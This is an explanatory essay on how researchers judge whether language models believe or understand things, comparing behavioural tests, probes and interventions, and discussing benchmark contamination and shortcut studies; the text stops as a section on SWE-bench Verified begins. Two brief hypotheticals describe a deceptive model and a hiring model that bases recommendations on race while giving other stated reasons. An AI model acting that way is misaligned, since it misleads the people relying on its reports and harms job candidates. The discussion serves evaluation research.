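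Friedman and Duede think this method is too fragile, and they use the difference between believing a claim and merely accepting it as their test case. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial, and reason and act consistently on that basis in court, but she wouldn't bet her house on it. Her acceptance could still meet many of the criteria on the list. A belief changes with the evidence but not with the context or the stakes, while acceptance depends on the stakes. A probe fitted to true and false labels can't show whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it. The probe may not even have found truth, since "widely believed by experts" would fit nearly the same labels.

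Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it can settle on "hat" as the last word while "cat" still influences how it builds the line. The philosopher Williams takes this as evidence that Claude lacks the kind of commitment involved in human intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people also keep a backup plan. They think that evidence from one isolated task isn't enough to choose between these readings.

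They propose studying behaviour across many contexts. They treat conversation as a model's environment and list four things to vary: its training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and the earlier text it can see. The tests should be severe, meaning that the model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. This makes the denominator of the likelihood ratio very small. To test for belief, one could keep the evidence fixed, make a mistake more serious and see whether the model still relies on the claim.

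Friedman and Duede still give mechanistic tools a supporting role. They expect important results from them, but they don't think those results will be the largest part of the evidence on whether language models understand.

Friedman and Duede's own example falls short of a severe test for belief. Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated or read about the issue and answered again. Both their stated views and their choices shifted. This is useful for predicting what models will do, and Friedman and Duede note that it holds whether or not models have beliefs. But a model that only accepts claims might shift in the same way, so the experiment doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance.

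Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closer. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a secret enemy), and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They asked 16 questions about every case. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, with the same stakes described in three ways. For example, they might tell a model to act if the probability is above 33%, to count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that pays 2 to 1.

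They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number for each case, a degree of belief z between 0 and 1. For each decision they fitted

logit P(act) = a + b × logit(z), with b above 0

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1−p)). A higher z always makes acting more likely, and a and b determine how high z must be before the model acts more often than not. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They stayed accurate for kinds of framing, and whole areas, that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Weaker models did much worse, and they often wanted a higher probability before acting when the decision was described as a bet.

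If the strongest models merely accepted claims rather than believing them, the state behind their answers should have shifted with the stakes. Instead, a single number fit their answers at all stakes, and adding a second brought no detectable improvement. The strongest models also acted on probabilities close to the ones they had been told to use. These results are what we would expect if the models held beliefs, and the researchers obtained them without examining the models' internals.

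The stakes existed only as words in a prompt, though, and a model may treat real ones differently. The inferred beliefs also weren't fully stable. When two of the models reasoned in writing about a case before giving a probability, differences in that reasoning explained about half the variation in their probabilities for that case. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief also requires a certain kind of internal state.

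Friedman and Duede's objection therefore works against probes as researchers have mostly used them, but it leaves open whether internal evidence could separate belief from acceptance. A researcher could record activations while the stakes change and check whether the state that the probe detects changes too. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself. Researchers would still need to analyse behaviour first to know that they should vary the stakes.

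### The parallel with neuroscience

Friedman and Duede model their argument on a well-known complaint about brain research. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer (not the Krakauer who wrote with Mitchell), Ghazanfar and colleagues argued that new tools for recording and controlling neurons had led their field to treat behaviour as an afterthought. They repeated the vision scientist David Marr's remark that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers.

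Krakauer and colleagues give the example of mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey pursues a goal and when it watches another individual pursue the same goal. Researchers concluded from this that the monkey understands what the other individual intends. Krakauer and colleagues object that no independent behavioural experiment had shown that the monkey has this understanding.

Krakauer and colleagues also discuss a case of complete internal access. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor that ran three classic video games. They could record from or disable any transistor, and engineers already knew exactly how the chip worked. The methods did not come close to recovering its basic cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. Krakauer and colleagues think it would have been better to start from what the chip has to do for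 someone to play the game. The case suggests that access to every activation may not be enough to understand a network. This doesn't hold in every case, because Nanda and colleagues did recover a procedure from their modular-addition network. But they knew in advance exactly what task the network performed, which is the kind of knowledge Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

Observing behaviour can also help researchers choose which inputs to test. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through an electric field, and for years researchers studied this sense by distorting the field across the whole body, which the fish treat as communication from other fish. After tracking fish as they caught prey, researchers tried small local distortions instead and found a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier experiments had missed.

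All this supports studying behaviour first, which is different from trusting it more. Krakauer and colleagues say behavioural research is, "for the most part", "epistemologically prior", but they still rely on neural interventions to test causes. They also stress that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, as when barn owls and gerbils locate sounds by different methods. People who think understanding is an ability can take this as a reason to ignore the circuit, but those who think it depends on inner organisation will take it as a reason to examine the circuit.

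Neuroscientists still disagree about where research should start. György Buzsáki wants it to start from the brain and derive psychological concepts from there. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, argue against him and defend roughly the 2017 position. The review *Neuroscience of Behavior* concludes that neither perspective is enough on its own.

Krakauer and colleagues want to study natural behaviour, but Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, doubts that adaptable species such as humans and mice have any definable natural behaviour. He thinks that highly artificial tests can teach us a lot. In one of his examples, prairie voles that lacked the receptor for the hormone oxytocin preferred their partner after five days together, as ordinary voles do. After six hours, only the ordinary voles showed a preference, so someone who ran only the five-day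 test could have concluded that the receptor made no difference. Friedman and Duede also face the problem of defining natural behaviour, because people use language models for an enormous range of purposes, and calling conversation the models' natural environment doesn't tell a tester which conversations to try.

### Whether internal evidence depends on behaviour

Van Duijn and colleagues rank causal evidence as the strongest kind, but they describe it as observing how interventions affect a model's behaviour. For example, researchers knew that replacing Texas with California inside Claude had worked because the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. A defender of behavioural evidence can argue that internal findings are open to every doubt about behavioural evidence, as well as doubts of their own, so they can never be more secure.

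This argument is based on confusing an observation with an inference. People doubt the inference from right answers to understanding, not the observation that the output was "Sacramento". The experiment with Texas and California doesn't rely on that inference.

People can calibrate an instrument on known cases and then use it on new ones. A thermometer marked at the freezing and boiling points of water can also measure the temperatures in between. Krakauer and colleagues describe how researchers did something similar with young zebrafish. By watching the fish swim freely, the researchers learned that a fish's eyes turn inwards when it detects prey and during no other behaviour. They can now hold a fish still, show it artificial prey on a small screen and use its eyes to tell whether the display is convincing. The eye movement is behaviour, but an internal signal could be used in the same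 way.

Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right. Researchers find an internal sign that is present for 90% of the questions, and the model gets 99% of questions right when the sign is present and 59% when it is absent. Using only the test score, they would give the model a 95% chance of getting any new question right. If they check for the sign before the model answers, they can change that forecast to 99% or 59%. They needed behaviour to learn what the sign means, but they can predict the model's success on the next question better with it than with the score alone.

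The dependence on behaviour still matters in two ways. First, researchers rarely have a theory that explains why a sign inside a language model would keep working in untested cases, as physics explains why a thermometer works between its marks. A sign that accompanies right answers on short sums may not do so on long ones, and researchers would have to test long sums to find out. Second, researchers can calibrate a sign only against something they can observe. They can observe right answers, so they can calibrate a sign of success. If understanding means having the right inner organisation, however, they cannot calibrate a sign of it, because there are no agreed examples of models with that organisation.

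Behaviour is therefore needed to check internal evidence, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy. Behaviour is also often the only evidence available. Van Duijn and colleagues find that behavioural evidence dominates for every ability they review, and that internal evidence is mostly absent for agents, which are systems that use language models to take actions.

### Which rule produced the answers

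Critics of behavioural evidence can reply that any finite test, however large, is consistent with many rules. Suppose a model gets every answer right on a test of 738 sums, each of two numbers below 100. It might be adding, or it might be adding and then subtracting 200 whenever the total reaches 200. Two numbers below 100 never total more than 198, so the two rules give the same answer for every such pair, including pairs that weren't tested. Real models can also get identical test scores with different rules.

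Inside the scope, it doesn't matter for predicting success which rule the model uses. Both rules always give the right answer, and Hoeffding's guarantee holds for either. The difference matters when someone relies on the model outside the scope, where one rule gives 225 for 150+75 and the other gives 25. Friedman and Duede accept this kind of limit. They say that behaviour in one context need not carry over to another, and they regard the resulting slow, case-by-case progress as suitably cautious.

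A tester can ask for 150+75. If two rules ever give different answers, some question will reveal the difference. But somebody has to think of that question, and infinitely many other rules will still fit the test after it is added.

The pattern of successes and failures can also narrow the choice. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a way to estimate several of a system's abilities and biases at once by combining its results with the demands of each task. This method can show that systems with similar overall scores have very different abilities. It is much less informative when a system gets a perfect score, because there are no failures to compare with the successes.

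Internal evidence has one advantage here. A model's weights determine how it will respond to every possible input, so someone who fully understood them would know which rule it follows. Nobody understands a large model that well. Researchers check their accounts of circuits on a limited number of prompts, and those accounts may fail on other prompts, just as a rule guessed from test answers may fail on new questions. But even a partial finding can suggest what to test, as it did with the name circuit. If a component seems to compare the total with 200, researchers have a reason to ask the model for 150+75.

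## The case for requiring both kinds of evidence

People who hold a third view think internal and behavioural evidence should normally be used together, with neither having priority. Someone uses both when they ask a model for 150+75 because one of its components seems to compare totals with 200. People who hold this view think a claim that a model understands something is well supported only when an account of its internals has passed causal tests and fits how the model behaves in varied situations. Van Duijn and colleagues take roughly this position.

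*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives an example of why behaviour alone can leave the question open. Maha is driving home by a route she has memorised when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven there from where she is. If she gets home with the children, she may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried every road or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn" that happens to lead to the school. If she gets home without them, she may have had a perfect map but met roadworks on every route.

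Finding a map in a driver's car wouldn't show that she uses it to find her way, since she may never have looked at it. We could be more confident that she does if she reached many different destinations, and if she went wrong in the way we predicted after someone altered the map.

### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

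Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs from people depend on rewards. For example, we can ask someone for the probability x of a claim and pay them 1 − (1−x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person who thinks the claim is 70% likely expects 79 cents from answering 0.7 but only 75 cents from answering 0.9, so they expect to earn the most by answering honestly. A language model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it. Smolin and Wilder were later able to predict models' decisions from a single degree of belief, which suggests that we can learn more from behaviour than Herrmann and Levinstein expected.

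Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs should mostly be true where the model ought to know the answer. To check this, researchers train a probe on settled claims, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and test it on others. A probe can pass this check without having found truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained successful probes on sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

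Coherence means the beliefs fit together. If the decoded probability of a claim is 0.9, the probability of its denial should be about 0.1. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same probability as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers check this by decoding too, but they don't need to know the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence is a weak condition by itself, because properties such as "most Westerners believe this" may meet it nearly as well as truth does. Burns and colleagues (2022) trained probes mainly to find coherent states, and those probes also proved unreliable with negations.

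Uniformity means that one way of decoding should work across subjects. For example, researchers can train a probe on statements about the locations of cities and test it on statements about the sizes of numbers. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Friedman and Duede describe later work by Bürger and colleagues, who found one direction that tracks truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. This could explain why earlier probes failed on negated statements, since a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't separate the two directions. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth differently in every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but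 researchers wouldn't know how to find them.

Use means that the state should affect the output in the way a belief would. Researchers test this by changing the state and observing the model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark altered activations that seemed to encode truth or falsehood, and this changed whether the model treated a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein want tests that go beyond true-or-false questions. For example, if someone pushes the encoding of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should stop recommending an umbrella for the rain. Such predictions are hard to make because behaviour depends on aims as well as beliefs. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would say different things.

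Decoding therefore covers three of the conditions, and intervention covers the fourth. To also distinguish belief from acceptance, researchers could repeat the umbrella intervention in situations where getting wet is trivial and in situations where it is dangerous.

### Representations that a model exploits

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what it would take for a model trained only on text to represent the world and not just the text. The proposed basis is structural correspondence, in which relations between internal states mirror relations between things in the world. In a rat's brain, for instance, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to fire together, so their activity mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a similar correspondence in language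 models trained only on text, where the names of similar colours produced similar activations.

Such correspondences are easy to find. The distances between states of a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy by chance. The finding about colours might also be a side effect of people using the words for similar colours in similar sentences, and the model may rely only on those patterns of words.

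Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence between its internal relations and the world in a way that explains its success. Later processing has to respond to those relations, and the system has to do better at its tasks because the relations match the world.

Researchers can change a model's activations to test whether later processing responds. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) took the change in activations that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to the activations for other countries. The model then produced "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. But the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the right city up the model's ranking. The models seem to use this relation between countries and capitals, though not in every case.

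To test whether the match explains success, researchers need behavioural evidence and must decide what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a geography question but still the right prediction of what people write. Williams bases the standard on how the model was trained, which can't be learned from a probe or a test score. Initial training rewards probable text whether or not it is true, while later training on human ratings can reward answers for what they mean.

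Yetman gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions.
- The state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

In Yetman's view, a simple probe can establish the first two, but the last two require intervening and recording how behaviour changes.

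Yetman disagrees with Williams that representation requires success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. This seems right about representation, but understanding requires more. We would hardly say that a model understands a subject if it encodes the facts and reliably misuses them, so Williams's condition is more useful for claims about understanding.

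Beckmann and Queloz cite both accounts when they argue that Claude exploits its Golden Gate Bridge feature. But turning the feature up changed a sensible answer into a false one, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the feature helps Claude answer correctly.

### How much evidence of each kind exists

Van Duijn and colleagues divide evidence about machine cognition into behavioural, representational and mechanistic levels, which correspond to behavioural, decoding and causal evidence. They rank mechanistic evidence as the strongest, because it shows whether the model uses the information it encodes. Their survey of the research on language models finds that causal evidence is mostly scarce:

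| Ability | Behavioural | Decoding | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding language | Extensive | Growing | Sparse |
| Modelling the surrounding world | Growing | Growing | Growing |
| Understanding other minds | Extensive | Sparse | Sparse |
| Self-knowledge | Growing | Sparse | Sparse |
| Consciousness | Sparse | Hardly any | Sparse |

No entry for agents is higher than "sparse". The causal column is empty, and the only entry under decoding concerns the design of agents, not their activations. Evidence is scarce partly because access to weights is restricted. Most researchers study small models and narrow tasks, and they can't easily repeat what companies do with their own largest models.

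Research on false beliefs shows how internal and behavioural evidence can fit together. Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave two fairly small models stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate. Probes could decode what the character believed separately from what was true. Steering activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' performance, even on tasks not used to train the probes. Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that the encoding of other people's beliefs was sensitive to wording changes that shouldn't matter. Models' answers to false-belief tests are also sensitive to such changes. The internal and behavioural findings agree, but they support only a modest claim about what the models can do.

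Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for agents. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest changing an agent's encoded beliefs while it plays Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to work out what the others know. The agent would have to use those beliefs without being asked about them. Agents also make it less clear what counts as internal. An agent may keep a map or notes in a file and consult the file before acting, and researchers can read or edit that file without accessing the model's activations.

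### When behaviour and internals disagree

In the table below, behaviour is robust if the model succeeds on new and varied tests across the range the claim covers. A general mechanism counts as found if an account of it has correctly predicted the effects of interventions.

| | General mechanism found | General mechanism not found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust behaviour | The claim is well supported across the range, and there is some reason to expect success just outside it. | The model has the ability across the range. It may use a mechanism that researchers have missed, or many narrow rules. |
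| Brittle behaviour | The model may have a good mechanism that it doesn't always use, or the account of the mechanism may be wrong. Only a narrower claim is justified. | The broad claim has no support. Shortcuts are a likely explanation, though a badly designed test could also hide an ability. |

Whether behaviour is robust depends on the range of cases the claim covers. Maha's right-turn rule might work from anywhere in her own city and fail in the next one. The same model can therefore belong in the top row for a claim about short sums and in the bottom row for a claim about addition in general. Beckmann and Queloz similarly recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, rather than how much language models as a class understand.

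A model can have a general mechanism and still behave in a brittle way. For example, implausible content can keep the circuit for syllogisms from determining the model's answer. A model might also encode the state of its world and still fail when a task changes slightly.

The right-hand column covers several situations. Researchers may not have looked for a general mechanism, may have looked and found nothing, or may have found narrow rules that account for most of the answers, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. Finding such rules is real evidence against a general mechanism, whereas finding nothing is only weak evidence.

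A successful search for a general mechanism can be much stronger evidence than a failed one, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the chance that the mechanism exists is 50%. If it exists, a search finds it 30% of the time, and if it doesn't, the search wrongly reports one 5% of the time. A successful search multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.05, or 6, which raises the probability to 86%. A failed search multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers it only to 42%. If the search found existing mechanisms 90% of the time, a failure would lower the probability from 50% to about 10%. Researchers may come close to that detection rate with a tiny network trained on one task, but probably not with a large language model.

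A probe can miss information that a network contains. In Othello-GPT, simple probes failed when researchers labelled the pieces black and white, but worked when others labelled them "mine" and "yours". Interventions can also miss a mechanism that has a backup. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike. Preventing only one wouldn't have saved the house, but both were causes. Yetman nevertheless concludes that if every probe tried has failed, the information isn't there. That seems too strong unless the probes cover most of the ways a network could plausibly store it.

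### Grading claims

One objection to this standard is that causal evidence is too scarce to prove most claims about current large models. The same problem applies equally to denials that models understand, because saying that a model only reproduces surface patterns is also a claim about how it works, and people usually make it without causal evidence.

Defenders of the combined standard can reply that support comes in degrees, as Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions do. They can grade a claim separately on its behavioural and internal evidence. If a model passes varied, fresh tests but nobody has examined its internals, the claim that it understands would get a high grade for behaviour and none for internals. This is more informative than calling the claim unproven.

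Reporting the two grades separately makes sense because more evidence of one kind can't always make up for a lack of the other. Suppose that 10% of models without understanding have narrow rules that cover everything on a test. These models will pass no matter how many questions of the same type we ask. Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.10, or 10, which can raise a 50% probability of understanding to about 91% at most. Raising it further takes evidence that would expose those models, which could come from an intervention or a new type of question. Since either could work, the case for requiring both kinds of evidence is practical. Testers rarely know which new questions to ask, and internal findings can suggest them.

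How much evidence is needed also depends on the claim. If "the model understands addition" means only that it gets sums of a certain length right, good behavioural evidence is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people can sometimes trust a system without examining its internals, for example when it gives reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. They see more need to look inside if a model interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and gives its reasons. It might base its recommendations partly on race and justify them in some other way. An employer could detect the bias by submitting applications that differ only in the candidate's race, but would need internal evidence to tell whether the stated reasons played any part in the decision.

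## How tests of behaviour can mislead

A language model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure (a false positive), or fail despite having it (a false negative). Most tests of language models have no built-in comparison, which makes their scores harder to interpret. By contrast, when researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the candidate's race, a difference in the responses is evidence that race affected them.

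### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the internet, where people also publish test questions, answers and discussions of both. Test material can also enter training data less directly. Many coding tests take their problems from open-source projects, and developers also train models on those projects' code and release notes. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) argues that models approach full marks on public reasoning tests partly because they have improved and partly because many of the questions have probably entered their training data. The scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

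Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also appear in a test and delete those passages, though this misses paraphrases. Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can check whether a model reproduces test questions or assigns unusually high probability to their exact wording. They can also write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the old and new questions.

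Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new questions to match GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By June 2024 the best models were scoring over 95% on GSM8K. Humans wrote every question in the new set, GSM1k. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the model has to work out the selling price.

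Comparing models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on new problems is fair only if the new problems are equally hard. The writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote new ones with the same number. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. They also dropped problems to match the typical size of GSM8K's answers, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108.

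Several checks suggested that the two sets were about equally hard. People trying to pick the one new problem from a group with four old ones were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's wording tended to have larger gaps. The strongest models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap. The affected models could still do some of the maths. Phi-2, for example, solved over half of the new problems, although its accuracy on them was 6% lower.

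Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models had no gap either because they can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them, or because their developers filtered the training data more carefully. The researchers favour the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for only its largest model.

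The size of the gap is also a poor measure of how much a model has memorised. Memorising a problem raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. If a model solves a share *a* of fresh problems and has memorised a share *m* of the test, regardless of difficulty, then

gap = m × (1 − a)

Memorising 29% of a test raises a model's score by about 8 points if the model solves 72% of fresh problems, but by only 1.5 points if it solves 95%. The strongest models may therefore have been trained on many of the test questions, but they could have solved most of them anyway.

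The standard remedy for contamination is to test models on new questions, but those questions don't stay unseen. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, but they had to send its questions to AI companies to test those companies' models. New questions also can't rule out every kind of imitation. GSM1k resembles GSM8K by design, so a model that has learned narrow rules for this type of problem could do well on both.

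### Shortcuts and altered questions

A shortcut can work on questions that a model has never seen. McCoy and colleagues (2019) built a well-known test, HANS, to expose shortcuts in judging whether one sentence follows from another. One such shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This often gives the right answer, but not for this pair:

- The doctor near the actor danced.
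- The actor danced.

BERT, a leading model at the time, did well on the standard test but usually answered "yes" to pairs like this. The method is to find questions on which the shortcut and the ability lead to different answers, as with the sentence about John's lost wallet.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the model's range of scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

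In a further test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to maths problems that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. For instance, a problem about the price of ten pencils might mention that three of them are red. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and models still struggled after seeing several solved examples of the same question. The researchers suggested that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

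GSM-Symbolic also treats the variation in scores between its 50 sets of 100 questions as evidence of shallow pattern-matching. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But suppose a model reasons properly and makes random slips on 20% of problems. The standard error of its score on 100 problems is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 18 points. A spread of 12 points is therefore not evidence of shallow pattern-matching.

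Many of the drops could also have been due to chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 models did significantly worse on the new versions. The new versions also contained somewhat larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. After allowing for the larger numbers, Długosz and colleagues found a significant drop in only 4 models. The other models may still have got worse too slightly to detect, and the re-test didn't cover the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

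Długosz and colleagues also changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the 8 models did worse. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program for a computer to run, which suggests it had trouble with arithmetic rather than reasoning. Gemma-2b recovered when the examples began by listing the known quantities, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what. For two others, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from training data. They say confirming any of these explanations would require internal methods such as patching.

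Altered questions can expose a shortcut only if someone thinks of the right alteration, and an alteration may make a question harder in other ways. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) alters GSM8K problems more radically, by redefining the arithmetic signs separately for each problem and including the new definitions in the prompt. For example, "+" might mean adding two numbers and then subtracting 2, so that 10 + 20 is 28. A model can't have memorised the answers to these problems. But people would also find them harder, so a model that failed them might still understand ordinary addition.

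The results from HANS, GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic come from models of 2024 or earlier. The re-test of GSM-Symbolic covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion weights. These studies show how a test can mislead, but they didn't measure how the leading models of 2025 and 2026 do on altered questions. The evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of test.

### Defining a concept without applying it

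Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a few questions are enough to expose it.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) define this assumption precisely in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every relevant example or definition into valid and invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the right rule. A keystone is also a valid test for models if models can misinterpret the concept in the same ways as people. When a model passes the keystone with the wrong rule, the researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. The concept is a more precise form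 of Trott and colleagues' worry that a test may be valid for people but not for models.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could apply the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Wrong answers overall | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
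| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge whether something is an example | 27.5% | 23.5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The first overall rate, 0.55, is twice the error rate on that task, because the paper doubles it so that guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

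*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. It also criticises the doubling, but wrongly halves the rates for all three tasks. Its most serious objection is that the researchers didn't give the tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to this kind of concern with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But without human scores, we can't tell how much of the 40% is peculiar to models. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

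Defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* therefore includes a simulation that counts a model as understanding a concept if it correctly answers ten further questions about applying it. Models met this standard 19% of the time after giving a correct definition, and 40% of the time after also applying the concept correctly four times. The longer test was more informative, but passing it was still a poor predictor of whether a model would answer the next ten questions correctly.

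The researchers also tested consistency, which doesn't require an answer key. They asked a model for an example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether that answer was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. On a broader test, in which models wrote questions, answered them and graded the answers, o3-mini's grades were wrong about 33% of the time. A Claude model correctly answered its own question about third cousins and then marked the answer wrong.

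Consistency tests can't catch mistakes that a model makes consistently. If a model used a 5-8-5 syllable pattern instead of 5-7-5 both to write haikus and to check them, all its haikus would pass its own test. Researchers can make such tests harder to pass by comparing more outputs with one another, for instance by checking whether a model's sequences of moves or directions all fit one possible world.

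More recent tests also find that models have trouble applying knowledge. *KLEAR* (2026) uses groups of Korean questions that need the same knowledge, but applying it gets harder at each level. None of the eight models tested did better at the highest level than at the middle one. When given the knowledge, seven of the models scored 83.3% to 100% at the middle level, and all eight scored 62.7% to 94.3% at the highest. Missing knowledge therefore explains only some of the errors. People who have the knowledge might also find the harder questions more difficult, so this result doesn't show that the models fail in a way people don't.

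A similar problem affects tests of whether models understand other minds. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures how much less accurate a model is at using someone's mental state, for example to predict what they will do, than at identifying that state. The questions about using it also require common sense and knowledge of causes, so a weakness in either could produce a gap.

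Some wrong answers may not show a lack of understanding. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test of whether models notice altered definitions. Every model missed 69 of the alterations. One definition described backup parts that stay off until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the altered version left out the quoted words. A model that accepts the altered version may not know what the term means, or it may know the term so well that it fills in the missing words, as many human readers would.

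### Failing despite having the ability

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is the ability someone has, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the language. The definition of potemkin understanding, read literally, does not allow for such slips, because a single misjudged example means that the model has the wrong rule.

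Ordinary features of a test can make a model perform worse than its competence allows. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual 256-token limit on answers cut some models off before they had finished, so they raised it to 1,000. Their marking software also took the last number in each response as the answer, so it could reject a right answer in an unexpected format. Marking some responses by hand didn't change their main results. In the study by Długosz and colleagues, Llama 3 8B often returned nothing when the format of the worked examples changed, which is little evidence of whether it can do the maths.

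Anyone could use this distinction to explain away any failure. To justify it in a particular case, a tester should name the obstacle, remove it without supplying the ability being tested, and check whether the model then succeeds. Raising the limit on length meets this condition. Letting a computer run the model's program is fair if the claim is about reasoning, but not if the claim is about arithmetic.

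### A coding test with both errors

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, has produced both false positives and false negatives. In each task, a model receives the code and a description of a fault, and must fix the fault without seeing the automated tests used to judge the result. Three experts checked each task before the set was released in 2024.

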